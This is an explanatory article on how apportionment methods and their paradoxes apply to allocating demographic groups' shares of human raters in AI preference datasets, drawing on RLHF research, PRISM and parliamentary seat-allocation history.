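# Apportionment paradoxes in weighting demographic groups within AI alignment datasets

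## Preference data, demographic groups and the problem of dividing places

Apportionment means dividing a fixed number of indivisible places among groups in proportion to their size. The familiar case is a parliament, where officials turn census figures or vote counts into whole seats. Some natural-looking methods give odd results, which mathematicians call apportionment paradoxes. For instance, a state can lose a seat because the parliament grew.

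Companies that build AI language models face the same kind of division problem. They train their models partly on the judgments of human raters, who compare responses and mark the better ones. People of different ages, countries or politics can disagree about which response is better, so someone has to decide how many raters to recruit from each demographic group, or how much weight to give its ratings.

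### How raters' choices train a model

A language model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and an internet gambling law. Developers correct this in several stages of further training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare two responses to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. A collection of these comparisons is a preference dataset. AI systems now produce some of the ratings. Lambert reports that synthetic preferences do about as well as human ones in academic work, but that the leading companies still guard their human data as a commercial advantage.

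A reward model is a neural network that gives every response a score, $r$. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a rater prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ at $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. Fitting raises the scores of responses that raters chose and lowers the scores of those they rejected. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely while keeping the language model close to its starting point.

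Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, compares the model in training, $\pi$, with a frozen copy from before this training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a record with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

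where $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the copy. Each training step makes the preferred response likelier and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger where the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round.

With either method, the total loss is the sum of one term per record, and no term takes account of groups, so a group whose members wrote twice as many records has twice as many terms. Unless someone adjusts for this, each group's weight depends on how many of its members were recruited and how many records each of them wrote. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a team of about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers, hired partly because their labels agreed with the researchers' own. For text that disproportionately affects a minority group, the paper suggests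 giving more weight to labelers from that group.

### Pluralistic alignment

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard RLHF treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one common truth. If the disagreement is real, fitting a single score to the raters' judgments amounts to holding a vote under a rule that nobody chose openly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) also criticizes this opacity.

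Pluralistic alignment means building AI systems that serve people with conflicting values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model takes on a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population would, so an answer favored by 30% of the population comes up about 30% of the time.

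Demographic shares bear most directly on distributional pluralism, which has no definite meaning until someone names the population. Sorensen and colleagues leave open which population to use for a general product such as ChatGPT. They also warn that a distributionally pluralistic model repeats harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

### Two ways to set a group's influence

A developer can change a group's influence by changing who rates or how much each rating counts. *Whose?*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, calls the first elicitation and the second aggregation, and treats both as choices about values that developers often mistake for technical ones.

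Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, built two panels from one pool of available raters. Such pools seldom resemble the population. The Hard Panel is a set of 145 raters drawn by a lottery that respects minimum and maximum numbers for each demographic category, and training uses only their ratings. The Soft Panel keeps the whole pool and weights each rater by the chance that the lottery would have picked that person. In their tests on Llama models, the Hard Panel performed best, followed by the Soft Panel and then the unweighted pool. The Hard Panel was drawn only once, so luck in the draw may explain part of its lead.

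The arithmetic of the two approaches differs in a way that matters for paradoxes. Let group $i$ supply $a_i$ raters and give each of them weight $w_i$. Its share of total influence is

$$\frac{w_i a_i}{\sum_j w_j a_j}.$$

With equal weights, a group's share is $a_i/n$, where $a_i$ is the number of raters in the group and $n$ is the total number of raters, so the share can only move in steps of $1/n$. With free weights, it can take any value, provided the group has at least one rater. Suppose a group supplies 5 of 100 raters and has a target share of 10%. The developer can reach the target by replacing five raters from other groups with five from this one, or by keeping the same raters and counting each of the five about 2.11 times, since $5 \times 2.11$ is about a tenth of $5 \times 2.11 + 95$. With weighting, the group's opinions still come from only five people.

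Both calculations assume that every rater counts equally before weighting. Sana and colleagues ensure this by averaging each rater's loss over the comparisons that rater made. Without this averaging, a rater who made twice as many comparisons would have twice the influence, so a place on a panel would have no fixed value.

### The apportionment problem

Suppose the groups have populations $p_1, \dots, p_m$ and the panel has $n$ places. The exact entitlement of group $i$ is its proportional share of the places:

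$$q_i = \frac{n\,p_i}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

The problem is to find non-negative integers $a_1, \dots, a_m$ that sum to $n$ and stay close to the entitlements. If a developer wants shares that differ from population shares, those targets replace the $p_i$ and nothing else changes. *Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible for apportionment* (2026) describes the task as "converting proportional claims into indivisible representation". Peters (2025), in *COMSOC Lecture 4*, a lecture on computational social choice, lists uses outside politics, such as assigning train drivers to metro lines by passenger numbers and teachers to schools by enrollment.

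The running example is an invented population with three groups: A with 45%, B with 45% and C with 10%. It appears here and in the chapters on rounding, lotteries, weights and model behavior. Calculations that use it are illustrations, not evidence about any real dataset, and so are other worked numbers without a named source, like the five raters above.

On a panel of 20, the three groups are entitled to 9, 9 and 2 places, so no rounding is needed. On a panel of 12, they are entitled to 5.4, 5.4 and 1.2, and rounding each to the nearest whole number fills only 11 places. On a panel of 26, the entitlements are 11.7, 11.7 and 2.6, and the same rounding gives 27 places, one too many. Assigning the missing place or removing the extra one requires a rule, and the paradoxes come from that rule.

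How places on a panel are divided among groups can change what a model learns. Suppose 80% of group A prefers response X to response Y, compared with 40% of group B and 10% of group C. A proportional panel prefers X by 55% to 45%, and a reward model fitted to those ratings scores X about 0.20 above Y. If each group instead gets a third of the places, only 43% of the ratings favor X, and the model scores Y higher.

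A single place rarely has that much effect. On a panel of 145, group C is entitled to 14.5 places, and losing one reduces its influence by about 7%. On a panel of 40, roughly the size of the InstructGPT team, it is entitled to 4 places, and losing one reduces its influence by a quarter.

### Where the likeness to a parliament fails

Groups correspond to states in apportionment theory, places to seats, and the panel to the house. The theorems depend only on the numbers, so they apply equally to raters and legislators. But a violation may not matter as much for a panel of raters, which differs from a parliament in several ways.

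A legislator casts one whole vote, but a rating can carry any weight. *Apportionment with Weighted Seats* (2024) extends standard apportionment methods to seats of unequal value and applies them to dividing a bankrupt's indivisible assets. The weights in that setting are given, because each asset, such as a house or a car, already has a value. A developer working with ratings can choose the weights after seeing who rated, and so can correct a rounding error that would remain in a parliament.

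People also belong to many groups at once. Each resident counts toward one state, but a rater may be a woman, over 65, a graduate and a Catholic, and a place given to her counts toward all four groups. Sana and colleagues set limits on seven attributes together, so their problem differs from the one stated above. Researchers can make each rater count toward only one group by combining the attributes into separate cells, such as women over 65 with degrees, but the number of cells grows quickly and many contain almost nobody.

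*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters, who hold no office, might have. As an extension of the designers, raters apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for, and the designers may overrule them freely. As evidence, they inform the designers about facts or what a community believes. As an authority, they form a "mini-legislature" that settles questions on behalf of the public. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater has any authority. A group of raters might acquire it if they are selected randomly or representatively and the developer consents, which developers seldom do explicitly.

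How serious a paradox is depends on the role raters play. If they are an authority, a group that loses a place because the panel grew has much the same grievance as Alabama did. If they are evidence about community opinion, losing the place makes an estimate slightly worse, and a statistician would compare that error with the estimate's other errors. If they merely extend the designers' judgment, the group had no claim to a place.

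### The paradoxes, and who has looked for them

Three paradoxes recur in the literature:

- In the Alabama paradox, a group loses a place because the panel grew.
- In the population paradox, a growing group loses a place to a shrinking one.
- In the new-states paradox, adding a group with its fair number of extra places moves a place between two existing groups.

All of these paradoxes arose in the apportionment of the US House of Representatives between 1880 and 1907, as Peters recounts. They were caused by the largest remainder method, or Hamilton's method, which rounds every entitlement down and then gives the leftover places to the groups with the largest fractions. A method free of the Alabama paradox is called house monotone, and one free of the population paradox is called population monotone. Theorists still use both properties as standard tests, for example in *Sampford Apportionment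 Satisfies Threshold Monotonicity* (2026), which concerns apportionment by lottery.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have run these tests on preference data, though researchers have studied related questions. The survey by Halpern and colleagues covers the voting rules implicit in reward models, the effect of near-duplicate responses and the limits of sparse feedback, but has no section on how many raters each group should supply. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) applies proportionality axioms to the trained model rather than the preference data. Its algorithm uses the comparisons to infer which mixes of opinion the raters could have had, and builds a policy in proportion to them. Peters (2024), in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, cites apportionment theory but proposes a voting rule that tracks each rater across prompts, so that a 40% minority gets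 its way on about 40% of them.

The work of Sana and colleagues comes closest, since it fixes demographic numbers on a panel and trains on the result. A later version, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their experiments compare the behavior of trained models and do not show whether a category would lose a place on a slightly larger panel. In November 2025, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* reported a wider gap, finding that no earlier work had examined how demographic diversity in feedback interacts with technical design choices.

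The largest-remainder method is already used in related research. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) tests how well AI personas predict human answers. It groups people into cells by age, gender and household stage, drops cells with fewer than five people, and uses the method to divide 500 survey respondents among the rest. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) names the method and applies it to demographic profiles for simulated users. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) describes the same rule for assigning leftover seats on panels of 40.

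These samples are for evaluation or for assemblies. An Alabama paradox is unlikely to show in a sample drawn only once, because seeing that a group has lost a place requires comparing two divisions. Companies, however, collect preference data repeatedly. Lambert describes contracts that deliver it in weekly batches, and Llama 2's developers collected theirs in 14 stages. If a company redivides the places whenever the budget or the census figures change, a group's number of raters can fall without anyone intending it.

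## What share each group is owed

A developer has to choose target shares before rounding, and this choice usually changes the groups' influence more than rounding does. Under the rules described here, the target share of group C, the 10% minority in the running example, ranges from 10% to 45%, while one place on a panel of 145 is only 0.7 of a percentage point.

Let $p_i$ be group $i$'s share of the population, where the $p_i$ add up to 1, and let $m$ be the number of groups. The table applies five rules to the running example. The last column gives C's combined share if it is recoded as two groups of 5% each.

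| Rule | Target share of group $i$ | C's share | C's share after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $p_i$ | 10% | 10% |
| Equal | $1/m$ | 33% | 50% |
| Inverse | $(1-p_i)/\sum_j(1-p_j)$ | 45% | 63% |
| Power, with $\alpha = 1/2$ | $p_i^{\alpha}/\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}$ | 19% | 25% |
| By who is affected | $p_i e_i/\sum_j p_j e_j$ | 40% | 40% |

In the bottom row, $e_i$ is the fraction of group $i$ that the AI system affects, assumed to be 10% for A and B and 60% for C.

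### Proportional shares

Proportional shares give every person the same influence, regardless of group. They also fit distributional pluralism, since a panel that matches the population's proportions should come close to its mix of answers. But a majority can outvote a small group on every question where they differ, and a small panel may include only one or two of the group's members.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, aimed for proportional shares within two countries and something closer to equal shares across the rest of the world. Their dataset covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and it later supplied the raters for lottery experiments. Most of these people then talked with language models and rated the answers, producing 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part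 in studies. They opened 300 places each for the UK and the US, to match the census by age, ethnicity and gender, because that was the smallest number for which they could get a guarantee of representativeness. The samples grew to 341 people in the UK and 386 in the US because cyberattacks interrupted some sessions, Prolific refilled the places, and the original participants then came back to finish.

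Outside the UK and the US, eligible workers were unevenly spread across countries. Of the 21,084 in Europe, 17% were Portuguese, 15% German and 14% Polish. All 6,584 in Africa lived in South Africa. Kirk and colleagues therefore ran separate studies for nearly every country with an eligible worker, 33 in all, including the British and American ones. They set quotas to give world regions similar numbers of participants, and capped every country except the UK and the US at 100 open places.

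The regions' shares were still unequal. People born in the US made up 22.5% of participants, people born in the UK 19.5% and people born elsewhere in Europe 20.9%. Only 4% were born in Asia, where more than half of humanity lives. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the two national samples tilt the dataset toward the West, and suggest that other researchers remove or shrink them if they need to.

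The same team tested what happens when part of a population chooses a model for everyone. They drew a sample of American participants, picked the model with the highest average rating in that sample, and measured how well it suited four populations: all the Americans, those who were not male, those who were not white, and those under 45. They drew either 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative sample, or 100 people who were all men, all white, or all 45 or older. They repeated the draws to get a distribution of outcomes for each of these seven schemes, then compared the distributions by first-order stochastic dominance. Under this test, one scheme beats another if, for every level of welfare, it is at least as likely to exceed that level.

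Larger representative samples generally chose better models for the whole population than smaller ones did, and samples of men chose worse models than representative samples of the same size. Samples of white people chose models that gave the population higher average welfare than those chosen by representative samples of 100, but left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular model was participants' first choice only about 45% of the time when they saw it next to others.

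Excluding a group can hurt its members even when the average improves. None of the schemes over-represented a minority, so they don't show whether extra places would help a small group. The American sample had too many white participants even after rebalancing, which tilts the population average toward their preferences. Participants chose their own topics, so a group may have favored a model because it was good at the topics that group chose. Kirk and colleagues could not separate this effect from a difference in values.

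### Equal and inverse shares

Equal shares rest on the idea that groups, rather than people, should be treated equally. The US Senate works this way, giving California and Wyoming two senators each, although California has nearly 70 times as many people. The rule suits a developer who wants to learn about every group's views equally well, and it stops the largest group from deciding every question by size alone. But it weights individuals unequally. In the running example, each member of C counts 4.5 times as much as each member of A or B.

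The inverse rule bases a group's share on the fraction of the population outside it. The terms $1-p_j$ always add up to $m-1$, so the share simplifies to

$$\frac{1-p_i}{m-1}.$$

The smallest group, C, now gets the most influence, with 45% against 27.5% each for A and B. With only two groups, the rule swaps their shares, so a 90% majority gets 10%. If there are dozens of small groups, the shares are nearly equal, because every $1-p_i$ is close to 1. It is hard to think of a principle of fairness that would recommend both results. A developer might use the rule to offset older data in which the majority already dominates, but the right correction depends on how skewed those data are, which is not in the formula.

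Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared proportional, equal and inverse weights in *Demographic Pluralism*, but applied them to opinions written by a language model, not to human ratings. Their method predicts how a country's population would answer a survey question. It divides people into groups by age and gender, plus whichever of education, religion and ethnicity a language model judges relevant to the question. The model writes several viewpoints for each group, and a model then predicts a spread of answers for each viewpoint. The method averages these predictions within each group and then across groups. The weights apply only when averaging across groups, so the researchers could compare the three rules on identical predictions.

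They tested the method with four language models on 28,763 country-question pairs from 131 countries. They measured error by Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the predicted spread of answers matches the real one. Equal weights had the lowest error with all four models, and inverse weights almost tied. With Qwen3-14B, the error was 0.2835 for proportional weights, 0.2757 for equal weights and 0.2758 for inverse weights. An earlier method, Modular Pluralism, had an error of 0.3369, so the choice of weights mattered much less than the rest of the design. On a smaller set of health and environment questions, equal weights had the lowest error with three models, and with the fourth the errors for all three weightings were within 0.0001 of each other.

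Weighting groups by their share of the population would give exactly the right answer for that population if the predictions and group sizes were accurate. But Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for larger groups. In the countries with the fewest resources, the third of groups with the largest weights had errors 13.8% higher than the third with the smallest. In high-resource countries, the gap was only 1.8%. The correlation is weak, and the researchers do not know what causes it. Their group sizes are also approximate, because they multiply the separate percentages for age, education and so on as if these were unrelated.

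Equal weights therefore performed best because of where the prediction errors fell, and that pattern has no bearing on how much influence a small group deserves. Wu and colleagues also warn against treating equal weighting as a universal rule of fairness.

An example in the paper's appendix helps explain why inverse weights did about as well as equal weights. For a question asked of Belgians about Germany's influence in the European Union, the method kept 29 groups, the largest with about 12% of the population and the smallest with less than 0.02%. Equal weights give each group 3.4%. Inverse weights, calculated from the listed group sizes, range only from 3.2% to 3.6%.

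### Degressive proportionality

The European Parliament divides its seats by degressive proportionality, a compromise between treating citizens equally and treating countries equally. The European Council's (2023) decision on the 2024–2029 term defines this to mean that, before rounding, a more populous country gets more seats, but each of its members represents more citizens than a member from a less populous country does. Every country gets between 6 and 96 seats. Germany, which had almost 200 times Malta's population in 2011, gets 96 seats, and Malta gets 6.

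A power rule with an exponent $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 meets both conditions. A group's claim, $p_i^{\alpha}$, rises with its size, and so does the number of people per place, which is proportional to $p_i^{1-\alpha}$. An exponent of 1 gives proportional shares and 0 gives equal shares. With $\alpha = 1/2$, group C gets 19% and the other two get about 40% each, so a member of C counts about 2.1 times as much as a member of A. The inverse rule fails the first condition because it gives larger groups less.

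*A power-weighted variant of the EU27 Cambridge Compromise* (Grimmett, Oelbermann and Pukelsheim, 2011) calculates the exponent the Parliament would need. The Cambridge Compromise is a proposal from mathematicians that gives each country five seats, divides the rest in proportion to population and rounds up. On 2011 figures, Germany would have received 104 seats, so the proposal caps it at 96 and redistributes the others. The power-weighted variant lowers the exponent until Germany's total falls to 96, at about 0.9, with no cap. Compared with the uncapped division, France drops from 83 seats to 78 and Italy from 78 to 74, while the Netherlands rises from 25 to 27 and Portugal from 18 to 20.

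Grimmett and colleagues had serious doubts about their own variant. It turns Italy's 60.3 million people into about 10.1 million "apportionment units", and they ask how anyone would explain this to an Italian. Grimmett and colleagues also consider the variant a breach of equal voting power, because the units equal a sixth of Italy's population but about a quarter of Malta's. They would defend it only as a transitional step, because the exponent it needs moves toward 1 as more countries join the EU.

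A fixed base plus a proportional remainder is easier to explain because it separates the places a group gets for being a group from those it gets for its population. Suppose each group in the running example starts with 2 places on a panel of 20, and the other 14 places follow population. Group C is then owed 3.4 places, or 17%, which is close to its share under the square root. *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise* (2011) recommends this form, and notes that some members of the European Parliament objected that a linear rule reflects a misunderstanding of degressive proportionality.

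In January 2017, experts presented the European Parliament's constitutional affairs committee with four methods for allocating seats among member states, and the committee accepted none of them, according to *Degressive representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019-2024* (2018). The Cambridge Compromise was hard to pass because medium-sized countries would typically have lost seats. The European Council has asked the Parliament to propose a lasting method by the end of 2026.

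Nothing in degressive proportionality itself picks out a particular exponent. An older argument does. In 1946 the British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose considered an assembly where each country has one delegate, who votes as the majority at home wishes. A citizen changes the outcome only by breaking a tie at home when the delegate's vote is also decisive in the assembly. If $N$ citizens vote independently, as if tossing coins, the chance of a tie at home is roughly

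$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}.$$

The chance that one citizen's vote decides how their country's delegate votes shrinks with the square root of the country's population. To give all citizens equal influence, the delegate's voting power must therefore grow with that square root, so a country with four times the people should have twice the power.

Penrose's argument transfers badly to raters. A group's raters do not vote as a bloc, because each comparison enters the training loss separately. They would effectively do so if a developer first reduced each group's ratings to a single majority verdict. Even then, their votes would not be independent, because members of a group often agree for shared reasons. If the group's overall leaning varies from question to question, the chance of a tie falls roughly as $1/N$ rather than $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the same reasoning leads back to proportional weights.

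Developers of multilingual language models use the power rule for practical reasons. There is far more text in English than in Swahili, so sampling in proportion to the available text would leave very little Swahili in training, while sampling languages equally would repeat the same Swahili pages many times. They therefore sample each language with a probability proportional to $p_i^{\alpha}$, where $p_i$ is its share of the text. Google's multilingual BERT used an exponent of 0.7, and Facebook's XLM-R and Google's mT5 used 0.3. At 0.3, a language with a thousand times as much text comes up about eight times as often.

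These developers judge an exponent by how well the model performs across languages, so they do not need to decide what Swahili speakers are owed. A developer could similarly raise a small group of raters' share until the model predicts the group's preferences well enough. That would be sensible if raters are treated as evidence, but if they are an authority, it would not settle how much influence each group is owed.

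### Shares by who is affected

A developer can also start from the people whom a system affects. A model that answers questions about disability benefits matters more to people who claim them than to everyone else. If $e_i$ is the fraction of group $i$ that the system affects, the group's share is

$$\frac{p_i e_i}{\sum_j p_j e_j}.$$

The InstructGPT paper's suggestion about labelers from affected minorities is an informal version of this rule. The rule's main appeal is that it gives more influence to the people who are more affected. Affected people may also know things that others do not, and Kirk and colleagues defend wider participation partly because local people have specialized knowledge of their communities' needs.

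Measuring $e_i$ is difficult. The number of users is easy to count, but it leaves out people who never use a model and are still harmed by what it writes about them. It also favors groups that the product already serves well. If a model handles a dialect badly, speakers of that dialect may stop using it, and their low $e_i$ would then give them few raters who could correct the problem. Another difficulty is that a general-purpose chatbot affects nearly everyone, so the values of $e_i$ are almost equal and the rule gives roughly proportional shares.

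A developer could replace the fraction with an average stake, so that someone who depends on a system counts more than an occasional user. But estimates of people's stakes are easy to dispute, and groups would have reason to exaggerate theirs.

### Splitting and merging groups

Suppose a developer recodes group C as two groups of 5%, perhaps older and younger members. Nobody's opinions have changed, and C still makes up 10% of the population. Proportional shares give the new groups 5% of the influence each, so their total stays at 10%. Equal shares give them 25% each, which raises the total from 33% to 50%. Inverse shares give them $0.95/3$ each, or about 31.7%, which raises the total from 45% to 63%. Square-root shares raise the total from 19% to 25%.

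The cause is easiest to see if each group's share is written as proportional to some function $f$ of its population. Splitting a group of size $x+y$ into parts of size $x$ and $y$ leaves its total influence unchanged only if

$$f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y).$$

The only non-negative functions that always satisfy this are proportional, $f(x) = cx$. Any other rule based on population alone will sometimes change a group's total influence when somebody redraws the categories. Shares based on who is affected also pass the test, because they add up person by person. If the developer measures both halves of C correctly, the numbers of affected members in each still add up to the total for C.

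Under a power rule with exponent $\alpha$, splitting a group into $k$ equal parts multiplies its claim by $k^{1-\alpha}$, before the shares are scaled to add up to 1. For two parts, that is 1.41 with the square root and 1.07 with an exponent of 0.9. A base-plus-proportional rule has the same weakness, since each new group gets its own base places. In the panel of 20 with 2 base places per group, splitting C raises its total share from 17% to 26%.

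Large groups can also gain from splitting. If group A, with 45% of the population, becomes two groups, its combined share under the inverse rule rises from 27.5% to 52%, so a rule that appears to protect minorities gives the largest group a majority. A group's share can also rise when other groups merge, even if the group itself hasn't changed. If a developer combines A and B into one "majority" category, C's share rises from 33% to 50% under equal shares and from 45% to 90% under inverse shares.

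These changes would occur even if a panel could hold fractions of a person, so a better rounding method cannot prevent them. A split can also be justified, because older and younger members of C may have separate claims to be heard if they disagree about most things. Equal, inverse and power rules need an independent reason for the list of groups. The European Parliament has one, because treaties determine which countries are members, so Germany cannot gain extra base seats by presenting itself as 16 states. Nothing comparable determines which ethnic groups or age bands belong on a list.

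### Who draws the categories

PRISM shows how much judgment goes into such a list. Participants described their ethnicity in their own words and gave 264 different answers. GPT-4-turbo sorted these into categories, and two of the researchers checked its work because it had made errors, such as labeling people who wrote "american" as white. Their independent judgments agreed in 94% of cases, and they settled the rest by discussion.

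The published data include a list of nine ethnic categories and a simplified list of seven. The shorter list combines 17 people in "Other", 14 Middle Eastern or Arab participants and 8 Indigenous participants into one group of 39. Kirk and colleagues did not give ethnic categories equal shares. If they had, these 39 people would have a third of all influence under the longer list and a seventh under the shorter one. Under proportional shares, they have 2.6% with either list.

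"Other" is an especially poor basis for a claim to equal influence, because its members may have little in common. Kirk and colleagues say that such categories have "limited or flawed real-world meaning". When they compared their American sample with the census, they put Hispanic participants into "Other", because more than 91% of the people in the census's "Other" category are Hispanic. The label therefore covers mainly Hispanic people in that comparison, although it excludes them in another part of the work.

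People who choose "Prefer not to say" pose a different problem. For ethnicity, 86 participants fell into this group, nearly as many as the 95 Asian participants. Some declined to answer, while others wrote something the researchers could not classify. If every group on the longer list got an equal share, they would have a ninth of all influence. Proportional shares require a population figure, and a census has none for people who withhold their ethnicity from researchers. A developer could spread them across the known groups by assuming that people who withhold an answer resemble those who give one.

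Kirk and colleagues left these participants out when they rebalanced the samples to match the census. They also left out the 21 PRISM participants who reported a non-binary gender, because the census data did not include that category. This group's target share in the rebalanced samples is therefore zero. Proportional shares pass the splitting test, but they can cover only people who are counted in the official statistics.

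*Demographic Pluralism* uses a language model to help define its groups. The model picks the attributes and then removes combinations it labels implausible. In the Belgian example, four of the 29 remaining groups are Muslim. All four are aged 15 to 64, and none has a university-level education, although Belgium has many Muslim graduates. The published list implies that Muslims have about 2.5% of the influence under proportional weights and 14% under equal weights. Equal weighting therefore multiplies the influence of the Muslims on the list, but some Muslims are left out of it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can exclude real minority groups.

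Finer categories make it harder to miss people in this way, but they make each group smaller. To rebalance their two national samples, Kirk and colleagues worked out how many people of each age, gender and ethnicity a sample of 300 should contain. They could not fill every category, and the final samples had 243 people for the UK and 230 for the US. Some groups were still as much as 7 percentage points away from their census shares. Some targets were also impossible to meet exactly because they included fractions of people, such as 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24.

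## Rounding shares to whole numbers of raters

A target of 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24, like the one for the PRISM samples, has to be rounded to one person or none. Simple rounding to the nearest whole number can fill too few places or too many, as it did on the panels of 12 and 26. The Congressional Research Service (2013) calculated in *The House of Representatives Apportionment Formula* that simple rounding would have given the US House 433 members after the 2010 census, two short of the legal 435. The methods below always fill the panel exactly, but they differ in which groups get the last few places.

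### The largest-remainder method

On a panel of 294, groups A and B in the running example are entitled to 132.3 places each and group C to 29.4. The largest-remainder method first rounds these down to 132, 132 and 29, a total of 293. C has the largest fraction, 0.4, so it gets the remaining place, and the panel has 132, 132 and 30.

No group can get more than one leftover place, so this method always satisfies the quota rule, under which every group receives its entitlement rounded either down or up. *The Theory of Apportionment* (Balinski and Young, 1980) notes that the method also minimizes the total gap between places and entitlements. However, it can produce all three paradoxes, which the next section works through.

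### Divisor methods

A divisor method divides every group's population by the same number of people per place, called the divisor, and rounds the results by a fixed rule. If the rounded results add up to too few or too many places, the developer lowers or raises the divisor accordingly and tries again.

Suppose the running example has a million people, 450,000 each in A and B and 100,000 in C. With 294 places, the natural first divisor is 1,000,000/294, or about 3,401. Webster's method rounds at one half, so it turns 132.3, 132.3 and 29.4 into 132, 132 and 29, which leaves one place empty. As the divisor falls, A and B both reach 132.5 at about 3,396, before C reaches 29.5 at about 3,390. A lottery therefore decides whether A or B gets the last place, for a total of 133. C keeps 29, one fewer than under the largest-remainder method.

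C does not get the extra rater, even though its fraction is larger, because lowering the divisor raises every quotient by the same percentage. A's quotient has to rise only 0.15% to get from 132.3 to 132.5, while C's has to rise 0.34% to get from 29.4 to 29.5.

The divisor methods differ only in the rounding point between each whole number $k$ and the next. Five of them have featured in American debates about apportioning seats in the House of Representatives. Thomas Jefferson's method rounds every quotient down, John Quincy Adams's rounds every quotient up, and Daniel Webster's rounds at the midpoint. The Huntington–Hill method rounds at the geometric mean, $\sqrt{k(k+1)}$, and James Dean's rounds at the harmonic mean.

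| Method | Rounding point between $k$ and $k+1$ | Between 1 and 2 | Between 29 and 30 | A, B and C with 294 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | $k$ | 1 | 29 | 132, 132, 30 |
| Dean | $k(k+1)/(k+\frac12)$ | 1.333 | 29.492 | 133, 132, 29 |
| Huntington–Hill | $\sqrt{k(k+1)}$ | 1.414 | 29.496 | 133, 132, 29 |
| Webster | $k+\frac12$ | 1.5 | 29.5 | 133, 132, 29 |
| Jefferson | $k+1$ | 2 | 30 | 133, 132, 29 |

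In the bottom four rows, A and B could swap places. Congress used Jefferson's method from 1790 to 1830 and has used Huntington–Hill since 1941. Countries that elect parliaments from party lists also use Jefferson's and Webster's methods, under the names D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë.

### Handing out places one at a time

There is an equivalent procedure that needs no trial and error. Write $d(k)$ for the rounding point between $k$ and $k+1$. A group with population $p_i$ and $a_i$ places so far has the priority value

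$$\frac{p_i}{d(a_i)}.$$

The next place goes to the group with the highest priority value. That group's value then falls, and the process repeats until the panel is full. The two procedures agree because a group's priority value is the divisor at which its quotient reaches the next rounding point. For the last place on the panel of 294, Webster's values are about 3,396 for A and B (450,000/132.5) and about 3,390 for C (100,000/29.5), the same divisors as before.

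The Census Bureau's *How Apportionment is Calculated* (2021) describes how officials allot whole House seats to the states. Every state first receives one seat. The staff then calculate priority values for each state's second to seventieth seats, 3,450 values in all, and the highest 385 determine which states get the remaining seats. Several employees independently write programs to check the results.

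A company could recruit raters in the same way, by working down a priority list until its budget runs out. Adding places to the end of the list never takes one away from a group, so divisor methods avoid the Alabama paradox. The choice of method affects how early each group appears, which would matter to a company that stops recruiting early. In the running example, C gets its first rater in ninth place under Jefferson, in fifth place under Webster, and within the first three places under Huntington–Hill. *Sequential Apportionment from Stationary Divisor Methods* (2025) treats the order in which groups appear as a more detailed description of bias than a count of places on one panel.

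### How far a method can break the quota rule

Divisor methods scale every group's quotient by the same factor, so a large group's quotient can move by several places before a small group's moves by one. For example, if a panel of ten is divided among five groups with populations of 824, 44, 44, 44 and 44, the large group is entitled to 8.24 places and each small group to 0.44. The quota rule therefore allows the large group 8 or 9 places.

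| Method | Large group | Four small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson | 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Webster | 9 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Largest remainder | 8 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Huntington–Hill, Dean and Adams | 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Under Webster and largest remainder, a lottery picks which small groups get the places. Under Jefferson, the large group takes all ten places, because its priority value for the tenth is 82.4, well above the 44 that a small group has for its first. Under Huntington–Hill, the rounding point between 0 and 1 is $\sqrt{0 \times 1} = 0$, so any group with no places has an infinite priority value. All five groups therefore get one place before any group gets a second, and the large group takes the remaining five.

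*Probability of Quota Violations in Divisor Apportionment Methods with Nonzero Allocations* (2026) distinguishes upper violations, such as Jefferson's 10, from lower violations, such as Huntington–Hill's 6. Balinski and Young showed that Jefferson's method can only cause upper violations and Adams's can only cause lower ones. Both methods violate quota regularly. California was entitled to 52.54 seats after the 2010 census, but according to the Congressional Research Service, Jefferson's method would have given it 55 and Adams's 50.

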